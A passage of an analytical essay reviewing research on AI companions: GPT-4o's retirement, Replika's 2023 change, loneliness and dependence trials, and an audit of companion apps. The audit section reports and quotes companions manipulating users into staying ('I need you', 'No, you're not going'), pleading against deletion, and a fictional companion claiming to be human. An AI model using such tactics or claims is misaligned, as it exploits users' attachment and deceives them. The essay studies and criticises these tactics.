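Withdrawing the model could itself harm people who depended on it. One user Lai quoted said that GPT-4o had "saved me from anxiety and depression". Neither Lai nor Wu measured how many such people got worse without it, and the lawsuits aren't evidence of how many others its removal protected. OpenAI's practice of switching models during emotional conversations is narrower than withdrawal and may protect someone in a crisis. But in 21% of Wu's collected posts that contained a demand, users objected to such interventions,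 including filters and other restrictions on the model's behaviour.

The reason for a withdrawal also affects how much notice is fair. If a model is endangering lives, the company should remove it quickly and offer support to the people who depended on it. If too few people use the model, the company can keep it running for some months while users adjust, if it is willing to pay for it. OpenAI gave low use as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, so it could reasonably have given more than fifteen days' notice.

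## Experiments and measurements on altered companions

In early February 2023, Replika's companions stopped taking part in erotic role play, a feature that subscribers had paid for. Companions that used to return a user's advances now replied with lines such as "let's change the subject". The change reached all users at about the same time and none of them had chosen it, so it gave researchers a natural experiment, an event outside their control that lets them compare people before and after. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) starts from this event. The latest version reports seven studies, the last three of them experiments.

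### Replika's change and the Italian order

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to immediately limit its use of Italian users' personal data (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, 2023). The authority objected that Replika asked new users only for a name, email address and gender, and did not block users who said they were children. It also thought that an app designed to improve people's mood could increase the risks to vulnerable users. Luka had 20 days to reply.

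De Freitas and colleagues write that Luka removed erotic role play worldwide in response to the Italian order. The timing makes that plausible, but the order covered only users in Italy and did not tell Luka to remove the feature. Luka complied by blocking access to Replika from Italy, according to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Removing the feature for adults in other countries was therefore the company's decision, even if the order prompted it.

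On 24 March, Luka let only people who had signed up before 1 February go back to their earlier Replika, with erotic role play restored. A week later, it told the Italian authority that it had limited sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February. Luka could thus present the same policy to existing users as the return of their partner and to the regulator as a stricter rule.

### Reddit posts before and after

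De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023, and used software to classify the posts' tone. Before 3 February, the forums had 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. From then until the end of the month, they had 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. Part of this increase came from a quadrupling of total daily posts, but the negative share also rose, from about 25% to 38%.

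Posts containing "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Posts that matched a list of phrases about mental health problems, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63. Those 63 made up only about one in 150 posts, but Reddit moderators were worried enough to put up links to suicide prevention hotlines.

The comparison has no control group of users whose companions stayed the same. It also divides "before" from "after" at 3 February, the day the Italian authority issued its press release, so some of the alarm may have been about the order itself. The researchers found that some users feared the technology would be banned or sold. Even so, a hundredfold rise in posts about refunds is hard to explain without the lost feature.

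### How close users feel to a companion

The researchers then asked 101 Replika users on Reddit to rate eight relationships, including those with a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, an app they often used and their Replika. For each one, they rated how far they could count on it when things went wrong and how satisfied they were with it. They also picked one of seven pairs of overlapping circles to show how close they felt. Replika scored higher on all three measures than everything except the family member.

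The paper's abstract describes Replika users as feeling closer to their companion than to "even their best human friend", but the survey asked about "your close friend", who may not be their best friend. The paper also describes typical Replika users as having few friends offline, so some may have had nobody very close to compare it with. People whose Replika had disappointed them were also less likely to be reading a Replika forum. According to the HBS AI Institute, De Freitas has since argued that people's psychological systems for giving and receiving care explain these bonds.

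In another survey, 120 Replika users imagined that things they often interacted with no longer existed. They rated how much they would mourn each one and whether life would have less meaning without it. Replika averaged 64 out of 100, compared with 55 for a favourite game character, 54 for an app, 53 for a voice assistant, 52 for a car and 47 for a brand. Only a pet scored higher. The gaps are modest, at 0.32 to 0.57 standard deviations.

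The score for brands suggests that these users either used the word "mourn" loosely or were unusually ready to mourn. The ranking is therefore more informative than the figure of 64. Replika's chief executive had helped the researchers post the survey in the company's official communities, which probably attracted loyal users. The comparison with game characters is weak evidence about fictosexual people, because the survey asked about a favourite character, not one the user was in love with.

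### From a changed feature to a lost companion

De Freitas and colleagues propose that the harm happens in steps. A change makes users judge that the companion is no longer the same one, which leads them to mourn the original and, as a result, to value the new version less. They base this on research into how people judge one another's identity. In one study they cite, participants imagined a pill that altered a single aspect of someone's mind. They were most likely to say that the person had become someone else if the pill changed their morality, followed by their personality and then their memories. The traits that seem most essential are generally those that affect relationships. By this reasoning, a companion should seem like a different one if it turns cold, but not if it gets a new haircut.

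The researchers first looked for these steps in a survey of 145 Replika users in the United States and Canada who had noticed the removal of erotic role play. By the time of the survey, in late April 2023, 81% had already restored their earlier Replika, so most were describing a loss they had since reversed. Users rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale. For each additional point of agreement that Replika was "not the same Replika" after the change, agreement that they had mourned was 0.67 points higher on average, and agreement that the change had harmed their mental health was 0.53 points higher.

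This is only a correlation, and heartbroken users may have been more inclined to say that their companion had been replaced. "Not the same" is also ambiguous, because people say it about a friend who has merely changed. Of the users' written comments that mentioned a change of identity, 56% described a completely different AI and 36% described more of a deviation.

For the three experiments, the researchers recruited users of companion apps through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants read about an imaginary update and rated how they would feel. In some versions the companion turned cold, meaning it lost interest in deep interactions and rejected the user's attempts to hang out. The experiments had 340, 320 and 302 participants after the researchers excluded people who used general assistants such as ChatGPT.

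| Experiment | What participants imagined | Average mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | No change, free version | 8 |
| | No change, lifetime subscription | 16 |
| | Companion turns cold, free version | 45 |
| | Companion turns cold, lifetime subscription | 59 |
| Option to go back | No change | 8 |
| | No change, but users can return to the earlier version | 16 |
| | Companion turns cold | 51 |
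| | Companion turns cold, but users can return to the earlier version | 39 |
| Improvements | No change | 14 |
| | Companion gets better at language | 21 |
| | Companion can talk to 8,000 other users and love 600 of them | 40 |

Coldness had by far the largest effect, accounting for 61% of the variation in mourning in the subscription experiment. People who imagined a lifetime subscription mourned more than those with the free version, but they did so even when nothing changed. Whether investment makes a change hurt more is uncertain, because the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers suggest testing updates on less invested users first, which might reduce total distress but would also mean experimenting on the people who pay least.

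The option to go back reduced mourning for a cold companion by 12 points but left it well above the level for an unchanged one, so Replika's offer in March 2023 probably helped users without undoing all the harm. The researchers think companies should avoid such changes in the first place.

The experiment on improvements complicates the proposed chain. The identity score measures how strongly people felt that the original companion was gone. Better language skills raised it from 18 to 46 but increased mourning by only 7 points. When the companion could love hundreds of other users, the identity score was 57 and mourning rose by 26 points. So people can feel that a companion has become a different companion without grieving much, provided the update doesn't harm the relationship. A company worried about grief should pay most attention to changes in how the companion treats the user.

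Random assignment supports only the start of the proposed chain. The researchers randomly chose which update, subscription and option to go back each participant read about, but they did not assign anyone a belief that the companion had lost its identity or a feeling of mourning. For the later links they used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The estimates fit the chain in both the subscription experiment and the one on going back, but the method assumes that the researchers put the steps in the right order.

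Coldness could also cause mourning directly, since rejection hurts even when it comes from someone who is clearly the same person. Part of the connection between identity and mourning also comes from the wording of the questions. One mourning item measured whether people would mourn "the loss of my original AI companion", and someone who thought the original was still there could hardly agree with that.

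The experiment that offered some participants the option of going back to the old companion comes closest to testing the middle of the chain, because the companion was equally cold with and without that option. But participants with the option may have mourned less because they expected to get the old companion back. The researchers had also planned to test whether the option weakened the link between lost identity and mourning. The paper instead reports that it weakened the link between the change and the judgement of lost identity, and acknowledges the departure from the plan. A more direct test would describe the same cold behaviour to everyone, but tell half that a new model was using the old name and half that a temporary filter was restricting the same companion.

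The experiments asked people to imagine an update, and their reactions after a minute of imagining it may not predict how they would feel after living with it. The Reddit posts and the April 2023 survey concern a real change, but nobody assigned it at random. Both kinds of evidence suggest that a companion's sudden rejection of its user causes distress, but they give much less support to the claim that a judgement about identity causes that distress.

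### Fourteen conversations with three OpenAI models

Many people who joined the #keep4o protest said that the models replacing GPT-4o lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested this in 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with a companion. A clinical psychologist wrote ten user messages for each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, romantic attachment to the AI and a retired person's loneliness. The researchers ran each conversation five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies. A language model scored every reply on six scales, using definitions drawn from clinical psychology.

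| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant (p = 0.115), and the newer models scored slightly higher on average. The differences in the other two rows were significant. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising that someone might be in danger, but more willing to give advice that, under the scoring rules, only professionals should give.

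The gaps between the models were much larger in some conversations than in the averages. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection on its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. The first result supports the argument that GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep, and the second counts against treating its successors as safer in every way. Each figure comes from only five runs of a single script.

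The three models' identical median empathy score of 9 doesn't show that they were equally empathetic, because it left little room at the top of the scale to separate a good reply from one that a user would remember for years. No human raters checked the scores, and the lead researcher founded the company that makes the scoring software. In the researchers' favour, they had expected GPT-4o to score higher on empathy and reported that it didn't.

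The test also used different models from the ones most protesters had lost or gained. Its GPT-4o version dated from August 2024, but ChatGPT users had got to know a later one. The researchers describe GPT-5-mini as the default model for free users, but the people who kept GPT-4o until February 2026 were paying customers. OpenAI said in its January notice that most usage had already moved to GPT-5.2, and it later moved old GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models. The third model, o4-mini, was in the study only because of a configuration error.

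Even with the right models, the test would not have reproduced what people experienced in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality on 22 January 2026 by updating its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The researchers used their own system prompt, which told all three models to "Be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations." Telling every model to be warm probably reduced any difference in their default warmth. The test also left out the saved memories and personas that many users had spent months building.

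### When users feel a loss that a test doesn't detect

The test may have measured the wrong thing. Replies score higher on its empathy scale when they recognise, validate and reflect the user's feelings. Captain Brandt, the invented ferry captain, might score lower for teasing Ruth about her driving test than a new model would for four paragraphs of sensible reassurance, yet Ruth would miss the teasing. The Decoder notes that GPT-4o was also known for a people-pleasing style, and none of the six scales measures flattery. If the newer models agreed with users less often, users might find them colder even though the empathy score stayed the same. Those users would have noticed a real change, though a company might have good reasons not to reverse it.

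The researchers offer a different explanation. They think GPT-4o was less consistent, and that users remembered its best moments and forgot the rest. GPT-4o did vary much more than GPT-5-mini in crisis detection. But the paper doesn't report a significant difference in variability for empathy, and o4-mini's empathy varied more than GPT-4o's. The researchers reply that few people used o4-mini for ordinary conversation, so its best moments went unnoticed. This may be true, but they didn't test it.

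They also suggest that users felt cared for when GPT-4o referred them to a doctor, and missed this when newer models gave advice more freely. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's January notice, in which the company said it was still working to address the "overly cautious or preachy responses" users had complained about.

Just knowing that a company has updated a companion may create some sense of loss. In the experiment on returning to an earlier version, participants who read that their companion was unchanged mourned more if they also read that they could go back. De Freitas and colleagues think the offer made them suspect a hidden difference. The offer raised mourning by 8 points, compared with 42 when the companion turned cold, so expectation alone is unlikely to explain a reaction as strong as the one to Replika's change. It could explain more of the reaction when a new model differs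 only slightly from the old one.

A company could test which explanation is right by asking volunteers to talk to both models, with their own persona and memories in place, without telling them which was which. If they reliably preferred the old model, it would have something they valued that the empathy scale didn't measure, and keeping it or restoring its manner would help. If they couldn't tell the two apart, preserving the old model would do little for them, and the company should look instead at how it announced the change and whether it gave them any choice. Until someone runs such a test, average empathy scores are weak evidence against a user's claim that her companion is gone.

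## Trials and surveys on loneliness and dependence

An AI companion can harm its user even if it never shuts down or changes. Someone who talks to the same companion every night might feel better each time but still end up lonelier or unable to stop. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to different chatbots or to other activities, and by surveying the same users for up to a year.

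### Attachment, heavy use, dependence and harm

Attachment is an emotional bond, which shows when the user misses the companion. Heavy use means spending a lot of time with the companion. Neither is dependence unless the user finds it hard to cut down or gives up other things for the companion. Harm means that the user's life gets worse. A novelist who drafts dialogue with a character for five hours a day is a heavy user but may feel no attachment. A widower who talks to his companion for ten minutes every Sunday may be deeply attached without being dependent.

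Questionnaires don't neatly separate attachment from dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one scale for "emotional dependence", meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. They used another for "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. The first scale comes close to measuring attachment, since someone could score high on it without ever having tried to cut down.

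Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, who ran the British trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked participants every week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Both teams measured harm with standard loneliness scales, and Kirk's team also measured depression, anxiety and general well-being.

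### Relief after fifteen minutes

Talking to a companion makes people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4 with different instructions. A caring companion called Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points out of 100, and a formal assistant reduced it by 2.1. A chatbot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no significant difference. Jessie's advantage was 0.50 standard deviations over the restricted chatbot and 0.38 over the assistant. The comparison with the assistant is more informative, because spending 15 minutes with a chatbot that can't chat is hardly a neutral experience.

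Participants also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, and Jessie averaged 71 out of 100 compared with the assistant's 25. The researchers think feeling heard explains most of the reduction in loneliness. In a smaller experiment, 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger.

They also ran a week-long experiment in which 314 people talked to the companion every day and 362 only reported how lonely they were. The first group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before each chat and 30.7 after it. The published estimates imply that the second group averaged about 36, almost the same as the first group before chatting. The companion therefore helped every day, but most of the relief seems to have worn off by the next day.

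In a later trial, 296 first-term university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the paired students had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats. The trial still counts against the idea that daily moments of relief from a chatbot make people less lonely over time.

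### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

People who used the engaging or neutral voice ended up less emotionally dependent than those who typed (β = −0.11 and −0.07, respectively). Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics they chose (β = 0.03) but less dependent (β = −0.06). These differences are small, and dependence was already low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The estimates also adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which the voices increased, so they don't cleanly show the effect of switching from text to voice.

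Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might well have talked for longer. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month across the groups, but every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

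### A model that tries to be a friend

Kirk and colleagues could vary friendliness much more precisely, because they altered the model itself. They used Llama-3.1-70B, whose internal workings outsiders can modify. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", v, which shifts those numbers towards relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They then added a multiple of it to the model's ordinary internal state, h:

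h′ = h + λv

The model was warmest at λ = 1, behaved normally at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. The typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as this model at λ = 0.28.

In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss emotional or political topics, and to use a model with or without access to earlier chats.

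| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points higher out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Reliance on the model | 2.7 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
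| Emotional health | No significant difference |
| Loneliness and social connection | No significant difference |

The friendly versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues explain this with a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

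In 23% of participants, sadness at endings rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers described as a sign of dependency forming. But if both measures had changed at random, each rising or falling, about a quarter of participants would have shown this combination. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When the friendly version also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11, compared with a cold version discussing politics. People who showed the pattern may still have had no trouble stopping.

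Attachment was strongest at λ = 0.5, not at the maximum, because people found the warmest version off-putting. New models have become more relationship-seeking every year since 2023, so companies may be approaching the level that produces the most attachment without aiming for it. Access to earlier chats made little difference to attachment. Four weeks of short conversations may not contain much worth remembering, and people thought the friendly versions knew them better even when those versions had no memory.

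The friendly versions also made people more likely to believe that AI is really conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect, so a notice on the first day may not protect a user's beliefs for long.

### Why comfort and dependence can both be true

De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a chat, while Kirk and colleagues measured it before and after a month. Ruth, who confides in the fictional character Captain Brandt, could go to bed happier every night in January and still be as lonely in February as she was at the start. If the nightly relief made her want to talk to him more but left her no better off overall, she would also be more dependent. And if she stopped ringing her sister because Brandt was always free, she could end up lonelier than when she started.

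*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested a real companion app, assigning 183 people to 10 minutes a day of either Replika or word games for 21 days. It also found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, though a trial of that size could easily miss a small one. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported a larger impact on their social lives. That measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, so this isn't evidence that Replika hurt them.

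Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist who worked on the student texting trial, compares chatbots to crisps in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She says a starving person should eat crisps, but they shouldn't replace better food. The comparison fits the four-week results, but it assumes that users have something better available, and some companion users say they don't.

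### Does loneliness cause use, or use cause loneliness?

A survey that finds heavy chatbot users lonelier than other people can't show why. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make people lonely, or something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. Surveying the same people several times helps by showing which change came first, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause.

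Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots socially more than before, they later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using them more did not predict a significant loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. The results suggest that the influence may run both ways, but the evidence that chatbots cause loneliness depends on how researchers measure it.

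The longest follow-up of companion users is *Living with AI Companions*, which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 again after about 12 months. People whose social use of chatbots stayed high had slightly lower well-being, and the researchers link this to spending less time with others in person. But they measured later chatbot use and the other two factors in the same follow-up survey, and someone who had lost touch with friends for another reason would produce the same result. Use at the start did not directly predict later well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

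An experiment that takes AI away can settle the direction of cause and effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Half the users went without for one day and half for two weeks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Among the 442 people who answered another survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

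This trial is the best evidence so far that using AI can make people lonelier, but companionship was probably not the reason. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. Someone with an AI partner might instead become lonelier during two weeks without AI, because they would lose contact with their partner.

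### Romance games and interest in human partners

Some of Mayu Koike's research on romance games is relevant to a different worry, that virtual partners put people off human ones. In *Virtually in love* (Koike, Loughnan and Stanton, 2023), three groups of heterosexual women, of 61, 104 and 78, played a phone romance game for about 35 minutes. Women who saw the male character as more humanlike tended to feel that the relationship was more authentic, and those who felt this were more likely to say they would want a relationship with him if he were real. This measures interest in the character, so it doesn't show whether the women became more or less interested in men in general.

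The third study came closer to testing that. After playing, 78 single women each had a five-minute recorded conversation with an attractive man about their ideal holiday, and two observers rated how flirtatious, happy and relaxed the women seemed. Neither the women's feelings about the character nor their change in mood predicted these ratings. The result doesn't support the fear that virtual romance puts women off men, or the hope that it prepares them for dating. It can't rule out either, because the study had no comparison group that hadn't played, and half an hour with a new character is very different from a relationship of several years.

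ISPR's *Loving a fake person* (2022) reports Koike as saying that people's mood lifted if they felt a connection with the character. The women who felt more connected did better than the other players, but in all three studies the players' positive mood fell slightly on average, as did their negative mood.

People may still want to use romantic video games as practice for dating. Koike, Loughnan and colleagues (2020), in *What factors attract people to play romantic video games?*, showed 281 Japanese students an advertisement for one. Wanting to play was linked to wanting to develop social skills and relieve negative feelings. In an earlier survey of 43 students, loneliness had no significant link with wanting to play. Most of the evidence on practice therefore concerns what people hope to gain, and none of these studies showed that players went on to date more successfully.

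### Who seems most at risk, and who benefits

People with few friends who turn to a companion for emotional support may be the most vulnerable. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of companion users in which this group had lower well-being. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who had used companion apps before ended up more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, as did those who trusted it more or saw it as a friend. Those more prone to becoming attached to other people ended up lonelier. These are all correlations, and a lonely person with few friends might have had low well-being even without a companion.

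That objection applies less to one of the trial's risk factors, having a chatbot with a voice of the opposite gender, because Fang and colleagues assigned the voices at random. People given such a voice were lonelier and more dependent at the end. But this was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the finding needs repeating before a company redesigns its voices.

Some people do benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study in which students given a wellness companion for six weeks reported better emotional and general well-being than students without it. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment, in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. In both studies, people used AI for a purpose beyond the chat itself. Dunn says that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely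 lonely people, who have the most to gain from company but may also be at the most risk.

### How the trials compare with bonds that last for years

The trials lasted from 15 minutes to four weeks, much shorter than some relationships with fictional partners. Kondo had loved Miku for ten years before he could talk to her, and one LovePlus player had been with Manaka for five years. Even the year-long survey of Character.AI users included few comparable relationships, since only about 12 of the 331 people still using chatbots described their relationship with one as romantic or intimate.

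The amount of contact differs even more than the number of weeks. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. Li, the student who lost her Scaramouche companion, sometimes talked to him for twice that total in a single day. The trial's heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, about a third of the average Character.AI's chief executive gives for the app's users.

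Participants also didn't choose their companion and knew when the study would end. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recruited people who already had companions but gave them a generic chatbot for a month of weekly sessions. Even if a study finds no harm or benefit after four weeks, someone who has spent three years with the same partner may still have been harmed or helped.

Researchers could not ethically assign people to fall in love with a chatbot for five years, but they could recruit people who already have companions and, with their consent, randomly change one feature, such as notifications. That would test a design choice on people with real bonds without taking the companion away.

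### Daily rewards, unprompted messages and time limits

None of these trials tested daily rewards, unprompted messages or limits on session length, so they provide only indirect evidence about design. Drawing design conclusions from them also requires the moral premise that a company shouldn't encourage use that does the user no good, though some laws already restrict designs that induce dependence.

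Daily rewards are the hardest to defend. The trials provide little evidence that talking to a companion every day is better for people than talking to it when they want to, and a reward for logging in gives them a reason to return that has nothing to do with comfort. Otome players, for example, said that daily tasks had become chores.

Unprompted messages need more care, because some are useful. Ruth might ask Captain Brandt to wish her luck on the morning of an interview. But an unrequested message saying that he misses her could bring her back when she was content doing something else, which makes it somewhat like the manipulative farewells that auditors have studied. De Freitas and colleagues' companion checked in whenever a user had been silent for two minutes, but it did this for everyone who talked to it, so the experiment can't show whether the check-ins helped. Until someone tests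 such messages separately, companies could leave them off unless the user turns them on.

The evidence for a fixed time limit is weak, because the link between long use and loneliness is only a correlation. A limit of 30 minutes a day would have made little difference to anyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial, so the trial can't show where to set one. A limit could also cut off someone in distress, or someone like Andrea, who found most human company exhausting. Limits that users set for themselves would help those who want to cut down, provided the developer doesn't offer to lift the limits for a fee.

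Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could respond to heavier use by becoming more emotionally distant and encouraging the user to see other people. Although the encouragement seems harmless, the distance could hurt users. De Freitas and colleagues found that people expected to mourn a companion that turned cold. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

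Making a companion less insistent on friendship from the start would be safer. People in the British trial gradually came to like the more reserved versions better and found them just as helpful as the friendly ones. The friendly versions were more engaging at first, but their lead shrank by 62% over twenty sessions, so a company that chooses its model from ratings of a single chat would probably miss this change.

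## Audits of what companions say about themselves

Most of the trials on loneliness and dependence used chatbots that researchers had set up themselves. Auditors instead download publicly available apps, message them as an ordinary user would, and record the replies. One of the most detailed audits covers what happens when a user tries to leave.

### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. More than half of the longest conversations included one.

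The researchers then tested six companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They ran 200 conversations on each app. In each one, GPT-4o played the user for four messages before the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and marked a reply as emotionally manipulative if it used any of six tactics to keep the user from leaving.

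| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to suffer if the user goes | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Hinting that the user will miss something | An offer to show a selfie | 16% |
| Acting as if the user can't go | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
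| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on talking | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says the variety of tactics surprised the team and that a search for any single tactic would have missed the rest.

Manipulative replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish.

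About a quarter of the goodbyes to the other five apps drew at least one manipulative tactic, not counting "You're leaving already?", which some people will doubt is manipulative because friends say it to each other all the time.

The audit can't show that the companies planned any of this, because De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the lines came from developers' instructions or emerged from training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters at random, so a line about grabbing the user's arm may have come from a character that someone wrote to be possessive. The choice of characters can't explain the result for Replika, because it provides a single companion, which it advertises as one "who cares".

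*Playing Games with My Heart* describes a more direct test, in which researchers told companions on five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion begged the user to stay and said it would miss them deeply, while Linky's and Replika's asked why. HiWaifu's character walked away, and Paradot sent a picture of the character with a blank expression. The test used one message per app, so it can't show how common each reply is, but it suggests that the replies in the larger audit weren't limited to the apps sampled there.

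### Why people stayed

To test whether these tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye message. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

After the neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When Jessie said she wanted "to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper's claim that manipulation increases engagement by up to 14 times comes from this comparison. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The other four lines also increased messages, words and time, but by less.

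Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain why people stayed. The researchers' mediation analysis suggests curiosity kept them in the conversation after "one more thing". It also links anger to the extra messages and words after all five manipulative lines, but not to the extra time, which suggests annoyed people wrote back briefly to object. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence on enjoyment, because hearing "one more thing" raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 but left expected enjoyment at about 57. The line worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

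Many people also stayed to be polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone replied to a manipulative line. In 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they did so politely or otherwise softened their reply. One participant reassured a chatbot that said it was afraid of being alone.

These participants said goodbye because the experiment required it, and none had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes. Guilt explained none of the effect, but it might matter much more to someone who has talked to the same companion for two years.

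The researchers also asked 1,137 people to imagine receiving each line from an app. On a 100-point scale, willingness to stop using the app was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after "I need you" and 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm. It was 43 after "one more thing", although people rated that line as more manipulative than the neutral one. "One more thing" was the most effective line and also one of the least likely to drive customers away, so a company that looked only at complaints and cancellations would probably never notice a problem.

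### Four kinds of statement in one conversation

Suppose Ruth is about to log off when Captain Brandt, her invented ferry captain, tells her that fog has closed the harbour and he is stuck ashore. She laughs, then asks him seriously whether he is a real person. He says he is as human as she is. When she asks whether he misses her while she's away, he says he does, every hour. She mentions that she has just paid for a lifetime subscription, and he promises to be there for the rest of her life.

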